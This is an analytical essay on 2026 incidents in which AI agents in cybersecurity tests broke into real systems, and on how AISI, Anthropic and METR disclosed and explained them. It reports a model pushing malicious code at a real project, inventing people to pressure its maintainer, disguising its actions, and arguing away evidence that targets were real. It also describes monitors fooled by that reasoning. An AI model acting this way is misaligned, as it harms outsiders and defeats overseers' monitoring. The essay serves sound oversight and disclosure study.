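In the AISI test, agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data, an exercise known as capture-the-flag. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were off, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

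A week later, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

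Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, the website that hosts the project. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. A few days of secrecy were enough because nobody had to write a software fix first.

AISI said it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, so it couldn't say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". It published anyway because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and said "that alone warrants attention".

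That is a good reason to publish. AISI's logs supported the words "possible" and "sustained". The word "new" needed more evidence, because Anthropic had disclosed another attack by the same model five days earlier. However, AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people.

AISI also published the number of runs for each model, which matters because the overall rate of about 8% (ten runs in 122) averages over seven models. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%. The true uncertainty is wider because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining to others working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

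AISI explained the agent's behaviour as well as reporting the facts. It wrote that the agent had "fundamentally" acted to complete its task, and listed contributing factors, including AISI's own failure to monitor the tests as they ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had made it look as if the agent could complete the task only by overstepping. But AISI added that this didn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes overstepped even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

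AISI gave a less complete reassurance when it said that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into Fable 5, its public counterpart. AISI's statement was therefore less reassuring for those organisations than for the general public.

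### What AISI learned by October

AISI then built a simulation to test whether the behaviour would recur. It wrote 100 fictional cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet, so the agents could not reach anyone real.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results in September. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider's project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The problem therefore extended beyond Mythos 5.

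The researchers also tested whether clearer instructions would help. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour, GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 26 of 50 runs. After they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. This supports AISI's suspicion in August that vague instructions had contributed, although clearer ones did not eliminate the behaviour.

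In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It received only an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated that message as permission in 44% of runs.

It is hard to know how far these rates apply outside the simulation. GPT-6 Astra often identified its surroundings as artificial, and sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues wrote that early versions of the test, including those used for the results in the model's system card, had this problem, and they made the simulation more realistic before publishing their report. The rates could also be too low, because some runs ended while the model was still in the early stages of an attack.

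On 23 October AISI returned to the harder question of what Mythos 5 had understood. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

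Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers asked it separately about the same situation, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise. They then added a section to the summary telling it outright not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fictional. Mythos 5 often took signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a planted character, although many real programmers use them. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the person it needed to attack must be part of the exercise. They found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real. They concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning",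 favouring conclusions that let it finish the task.

They also reported results from the simulated challenges for eight models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
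| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

AISI declined to conclude that Anthropic's newer models are much safer, although they seem to be. The newer models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-5.5's result of zero is not very reassuring either, because when it abandoned an attack, it mainly gave practical obstacles as the reason.

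By late October AISI had evidence on both questions it had left open in August. It had found that several models would behave this way in simulated cybersecurity challenges, but it still had no evidence about other kinds of work. It also had a likely account of Mythos 5's reasoning, though only indirect evidence that training had caused it. None of this required AISI to retract its August description of what had happened.

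### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. It had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

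Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described what three models had done. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database of several hundred records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

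Anthropic moved about as fast as AISI did. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the search, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations, but it had reached only two by the time it published. Neither had detected the intrusion, so the private notice was useful to them whatever had caused the attack.

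Anthropic then described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic said the faulty set-up had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the simulation. It also said the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

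The post hedged some of this, warning that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison and promising updates. But from the facts it reported, a careful reader could have doubted on the first day that a network setting was most of the problem. Opus 4.7 had eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, then took the date, 2026, as proof that its surroundings were staged.

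### The revision of 9 September

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

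In the same investigation, Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, also built on a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If the reviewer in the larger search also accepted this kind of reasoning, it might have missed similar cases despite the search's size.

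In the revision, Anthropic also changed its explanation, now attributing the models' behaviour to biased reasoning, which dismissed signs that the internet was real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts while changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another test, the researchers showed copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to judge that the responses came from a real system.

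| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | Three | Four |
| Main explanation | Mostly an operational failure | An operational failure that exposed biased and reckless behaviour |
| Mythos 5's statements that it was in a simulation | Evidence of a sincere mistake | Probably a product of biased reasoning |
| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck, since it continued in most reruns |
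| Filters on Anthropic's public models | Would have blocked the attacks | Would have blocked the three original attacks, according to tests on the transcripts |

The last row shows that one of the early reassurances held up when tested. Anthropic also made small corrections openly. In a note dated 10 September, it corrected the time the malicious software had been available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had gained access to from several to one.

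Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It added that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. Haste explains why the analysis was thin, but not why Anthropic drew a conclusion from it. The company could have published the same events on the same day, written that it did not yet know why the models had continued, and given the count as "at least three incidents".

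Only Anthropic could have provided some of the new explanation. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. It chose the version without these exercises, which its employees found much more usable. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. AISI could study Mythos 5's reasoning in great detail, but its researchers noted that they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

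The later research produced very different figures for how often the models behaved harmfully. In Anthropic's own simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. AISI's figures for the two newer models were 1% and 0.3%. Anthropic's count included acts such as faking an identity, while AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither set of figures is an estimate of how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use.

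### False reassurance

Anthropic's July explanation is an example of *false reassurance*, an early statement that makes a hazard look smaller than later evidence shows it to be. Such a statement can be worse than silence because it gives people a reason to stop investigating.

A small change to the invented case of the leaking office agent shows how this happens. Suppose the hospital switches the agent off whenever it thinks the probability of a fault in the agent is above 5%. The overseer reports a leak and adds, on weak evidence, that a badly configured folder caused it. The hospital corrects its folder settings, lowers its estimate of the probability that the agent is faulty from 30% to 3%, and switches the agent back on. If the agent was at fault, the hospital is now less safe than if the overseer had reported only the leak.

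After 30 July, a company that accepted Anthropic's account might similarly have checked its network settings without testing how its AI agents behaved when a task seemed impossible. Nobody has documented any harm of this kind, and the revision came after only six weeks. But the explanation did spread. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation", without attributing this interpretation to Anthropic in that sentence.

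Anthropic was reporting on its own products, which gave it an interest in the milder explanation. A company can quickly correct a network setting, but a model that produces arguments for disregarding evidence of harm is a defect in its product. Anthropic needn't have misled anyone deliberately, since people who have worked on a product for years may sincerely find the harmless explanation more plausible. Somebody else should therefore check it.

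AISI was an overseer, but it was reporting on its own tests, so it had an interest in how the incident was explained. Blaming the models would have drawn attention away from its decision to leave internet access open. To its credit, it wrote that it had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as the models improved. It also called the incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That gave AISI too much credit, because it found the attack through general security monitoring after the fact.

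Even a careful statement can reassure people too much if they miss what it covers. In September, Anthropic wrote that its models had never tried to conceal evidence in the four incidents. It said the assessment excluded the AISI incident, but a hurried reader could easily have taken the claim about concealment as a general finding about Mythos 5. AISI had reported a month earlier that when someone publicly challenged the agent in that incident, it edited its previous activity to look harmless.

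Anthropic's account of that incident was much harsher than its July post. It appeared the same day as AISI's October analysis, after the two organisations had shared transcripts and findings. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarised the model's behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty".

### Facts first and causes later

Accident investigators have a long-established way to avoid this problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days. This report gives the facts gathered so far and leaves the "probable cause" to the final report, which often takes one to two years.

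In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. About a month later, the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report said that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing. In 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision. Airlines could check the bolts on similar planes long before anyone had established why the four were missing.

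An early report on an AI incident could follow the same pattern. It would cover what the agent did and when, how many runs the investigators had examined, what instructions and access the agent had, and whom it had affected. Customers and other developers can act on all of this information without knowing the cause.

It is easiest to mistake a causal explanation for a fact when describing what an AI model knew. Anyone with the transcript can check the statement "the model wrote that the target was simulated," but "the model believed the target was simulated" is an explanation. Investigators may rely heavily on a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out that both come from the model under investigation and are hard to verify.

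A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also poor evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a finding from OpenAI that models expressed this idea in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic, where the work was real. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model says nothing is real. This protects against false reassurance, but it could lead an evaluator to overstate the danger from a model that correctly recognised a simulation.

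Leaving out the cause doesn't make a report neutral. A report that opens with "the instructions told the model that it had no internet access" will sound like an excuse to many readers, while one that opens with the invented people will suggest malice. Both facts can be true, so it helps to give them in the order they happened and to publish the transcript when it is safe to do so, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5's attack.

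Sometimes people need to know the cause before they can choose a precaution. If a network setting was the only cause, closing the connection solves the problem. If the model caused the problem, customers should also limit what it can do in ordinary work. An early report shouldn't present only the milder explanation. It can name both, describe what evidence would distinguish them, and recommend easy precautions against each.

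The NTSB doesn't build or fly the planes it investigates, an advantage that AISI and Anthropic lacked. It lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts but writes the conclusions itself. AISI and Anthropic each investigated an incident they were partly responsible for, and both arranged for an independent review by METR.

AI overseers should also work faster than the NTSB, because a month is a long time to wait for the facts when a model is still in use. AISI took only a week to publish a useful factual account, and less than three months to follow it with a likely explanation. Overseers can rerun an agent from the moment before it went wrong, as AISI and Anthropic did, whereas crash investigators can't repeat a flight.

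### Were the disclosures publicity?

Some commentators suspected the companies were advertising. Before the incidents, Tom's Hardware had described Anthropic's marketing of Mythos as perhaps "deliberately fearmongering for attention". In *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, Constellation Research compared Anthropic and OpenAI to "dueling banjos" and linked to another of its articles, headed "Real worry or marketing?" Fortune (2026) called OpenAI "Anthropic's bitter rival in the AI race".

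Anthropic's July post played the danger down, which doesn't fit the suspicion that it was fearmongering for publicity. It ended with a list of ways Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's, all of them favorable to Anthropic. The suspicion has some basis, because a story about a model that can break into companies also advertises how capable the model is. But if a desire for publicity influenced the post, Anthropic was probably trying to look careful.

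AISI's report is the strongest evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the danger. AISI, a government institute that doesn't sell Mythos 5, caught the same model attacking real targets in a separate test. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and Constellation Research reported that OpenAI had confirmed AISI's findings. The September revision also contained admissions that a company would be unlikely to make for publicity, including the one about the training exercises. A company that wants publicity may still be telling the truth, so evidence that outsiders can check is more useful than speculation about its motives.

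Much of the coverage included AISI's caveats. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, repeated AISI's request for "caution and nuance" and its admission that the test's design had partly enabled the behaviour. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage in which AISI said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real. Dunton also reported the limits of the test, but the summary above the article said that the models "went rogue". An overseer can't prevent summaries like that, even when its caveats are as easy to quote as AISI's.

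According to The Record, the companies' announcements had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability and how developers should disclose such events. *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (Callahan, 2026) reported that the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act thought AISI's findings made the bill more urgent. AISI's report had left open how often the behaviour occurred and what caused it, so an overseer should expect people to use an early finding for purposes that its evidence can't yet support.

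### What changed afterwards

AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. In August it promised finer control over which sites agents can reach and monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. By then it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported extensive further work on security and monitoring and described the August report as "a first step".

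Anthropic described its changes on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They included monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Its pre-release tests now include, for the first time, a wrongly configured exercise with no permitted solution. It is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Clear criteria would make it harder to delay an embarrassing finding if Anthropic publishes them and others can check whether it follows them.

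Early disclosure helped most clearly at the start of this sequence. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar incidents, and Anthropic found intrusions that had gone unnoticed since the spring. It didn't need a full explanation of OpenAI's incident to start searching. Without the announcement, the affected companies might have learned of the intrusions much later.

Not every tester acted on OpenAI's warning, however. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests two days after the announcement, but AISI continued its tests with internet access, and its agents began their attacks on 25 July, two days after Anthropic stopped. OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown software flaw, whereas AISI had chosen to allow internet access, so the risk to its own tests may have been less obvious. A short addition to OpenAI's announcement advising other testers to cut off internet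 access until they had checked their agents' behaviour might have made that risk clearer.

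## What developers can delay, redact or veto, and what the law requires

AISI and Anthropic could publish within about a week because each was reporting on its own tests. An overseer that finds similar behaviour while working inside a developer's systems usually has to check its access agreement first. That agreement, signed before testing, determines who sees the draft, what the developer may cut and whether it can stop publication.

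### Four powers over a report

A *veto* lets the developer stop a report from being published. A developer with a veto can also delay a report for months by neither approving nor refusing it.

The effect of a *redaction right*, the power to remove information from a report, depends on what it covers. For example, if an office agent leaked files in a test, a developer allowed to remove anything that isn't already public could cut the number of test runs, the setting that triggered the leak or the leak itself.

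An *accuracy review* lets the developer read the draft and point out mistakes, while the overseer decides what to change. The FDA does this when it asks drug companies to check facts before it issues a warning. A *right to disclose redactions* lets the overseer tell readers that the developer removed something and whether it mattered, though readers still don't get the evidence.

Secret vetoes can mislead people even if every published report is honest. Suppose overseers finish 100 reviews, and 20 of them raise a serious concern. If developers block half of those 20 and nobody may mention it, the public sees 90 reviews, of which 10 (11%) raise a serious concern, when the true figure is 20%. If the overseers may announce that developers blocked ten reviews, readers can guess that those reviews raised serious concerns.

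Delaying publication also allows preventable harm. The agent in the earlier example would leak at a steady rate for twelve weeks, so a one-week accuracy review would allow about 8% of the preventable harm, and a six-week argument over redactions would allow half of it.

### METR's agreements with developers

METR has worked under several kinds of agreement, which it usually describes in its reports. The redactions to its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 were fairly small. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that they covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of them affected the conclusions.

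In 2026 METR saw much more, on varying terms:

| Report | Subject | What METR could see | How a developer could limit the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI agents inside four companies | Internal models and non-public information | Leave silently, or redact its own information |
| August | OpenAI's Hugging Face incident | Six days on site | Redact |
| October | Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact |
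| November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data | Redact non-public information, but not conceal that it had |

The companies had no right to approve the text of the May report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. But any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the release of its private information. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

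In May, METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note to readers. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies influenced these terms, and that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

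The August investigation was much narrower than the full investigations by outside researchers that METR had proposed in July for incidents like OpenAI's. The Decoder reported that a full investigation would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, which could take weeks or months. METR suggested that narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

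Six days on site is enough for the first stage but not the second, so an agreement for this kind of work should provide for two publications, with stricter limits on redaction in the first. The developer has less reason to redact a list of what an agent did, when and to whom, because such a list seldom reveals how the company trains its models.

In May, METR agreed to stay silent if a company left. In October, it adopted clearer rules on transparency. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR may disclose whether a company used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed, so METR can at least tell readers when evidence is missing from a published report.

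Six days after METR published those rules, it released a review begun under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but not in the conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms for later work.

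The October review was uncut even though its contract had the harshest terms on paper, while the November review was heavily redacted under clearer terms. This is probably because the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen far more of the company's secrets. Deeper access gives an overseer better evidence, but it also means the developer will want to remove more from the review.

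### The November redactions

The November assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. If AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before safety researchers can prepare for them.

*UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI and saw a substantial risk that the pace would increase further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

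METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers would have lost little by relying on METR's judgement if the evidence had been clear, but when experts can reasonably disagree about what evidence means, readers need to see it to judge whether they agree with the conclusion.

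Even so, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found when it compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested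 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public and private versions had the same central estimate, but readers of the public version could not tell how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was. If the threshold is two, an estimate of 1.97 warrants much more caution than one of 1.2, but "not yet by a factor of 2" describes both. Only someone who had read the private version could have pointed this out, so METR's access helped the public even though Anthropic kept most of the evidence private.

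### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons to keep some of what overseers see out of public reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic's solution is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions and the reasons for them. It has begun doing this with METR and is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

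Overseers can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but a developer can still reasonably ask how an overseer will store confidential information. Public reports should leave out any working method for getting around a safeguard.

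Accuracy is a reason to let developers read a draft but not to let them veto it. The companies' comments improved METR's reports in both May and October, and METR could have made the same corrections by showing them the drafts without giving them a veto.

Trade secrets are the hardest case. Anthropic told METR that the November redactions removed confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason to redact, and also a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular cut. Because the company benefits commercially from redactions it makes on safety grounds, someone without a stake in its sales should check them.

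### Why critics don't trust the arrangement

Some critics object to the secrecy and others to the overseer's dependence. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, objected to the secrecy in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. Companies don't make standard claims about safety that an auditor can confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on tests of its behaviour because its training taught it to.

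A financial auditor can publish a short opinion because readers know which accounting rules the auditor applied. METR had no such rules in November, so its conclusions depended more on its own judgement. Cotra's objection is therefore strongest for the kind of evidence Anthropic removed, and weaker for a simple observation such as "the agent sent a file to an outside address."

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) goes further and argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check, mainly because of its close ties to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands, and estimates that the free use of models METR accepts from AI companies is worth millions of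 dollars. METR's recent funding also included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges traces that money to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

The objection Gyges ranks last is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank can't send its supervisors away, and they work for a government that can punish the bank.

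These ties have not stopped METR from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. METR's disagreement about the early-warning threshold in November was also unwelcome to Anthropic. So Gyges is wrong if the claim is that METR can't contradict the company at all. But published criticism can't show what METR decided to leave out, and METR's own description of the May report suggests that the pressure has some effect.

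Overseers can also lose access without a formal dispute. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). About a month earlier, AISI had described another Anthropic model's attack on a real open-source project. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage calling the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

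There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI, and the two cooperated closely on the incident in October. By then AISI had also run its own tests on Mythos 5.1, but only after the release, when a finding could no longer affect it. An overseer that depends on voluntary access can't be sure it will get access to the next model after a harsh report, so it may hold back even if no developer ever threatens it.

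### Parliament asks for the evidence

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted November report. Faisal writes that Byrne gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called its findings serious. White wrote that the redactions protected highly sensitive commercial information that could accelerate other developers. White gave this one general reason for all the redactions and conceded the critics' main point: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that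 the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case against publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that a committee could still read it in private. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the better argument on this point. Anthropic's stated reason is that rivals could use the information, but they can't use a document they never see. The report could still leak, though Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few people read it on the company's premises without taking a copy. Anthropic might reasonably worry that legislatures in other countries would then ask for the same access. But if it believes no legislature can keep a secret, it should say so and propose another reader, such as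 technical staff at AISI, who could tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Commons committees can formally demand documents but have little practical power to force a company to comply. American legislators have had trouble getting answers too. In a follow-up letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress repeated a question that Anthropic had not answered about the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. They asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity, such as unexpected network traffic, before 23 July.

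### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required AI developers to report some incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, will also require them to report some incidents when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets more exact deadlines for companies that sign it.

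| Rules | Who reports, and what | To whom, and how fast | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models report "critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models report safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | A yearly report from the office |
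| EU code | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk" report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, within 2 to 15 days | Nothing automatically |

The EU deadline depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Like the EU's rules for software vendors, this timetable lets a developer report before it understands what happened. The code also covers cases in which the developer isn't certain that its model was responsible but thinks it reasonably likely.

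These rules mostly concern harm that has already happened, whereas a provisional warning is usually about possible future harm. SB 53 counts an incident as critical if someone dies or is injured because a model's weights were stolen or the developer lost control of the model. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

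Only one category in SB 53 requires no actual harm. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Evaluators find most of their warning signs in such tests, so their findings would rarely trigger the 15-day deadline. The attacks that AISI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer would probably not have triggered it either, since nobody was injured and the models mainly deceived outsiders.

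SB 53's other requirements help the public more. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must describe in it their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. California thus requires for developers' own documents roughly what METR negotiated for its reports.

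The UK still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. The House of Commons science committee has asked the government whether these remain sufficient or whether it is considering new legal requirements.

### What the law gives an outside evaluator

None of these rules gives outside evaluators a general right to publish what they learned under a confidentiality agreement, or requires them to report anything. If METR found a serious fault while working at Anthropic, the contract would still determine what METR could tell the public.

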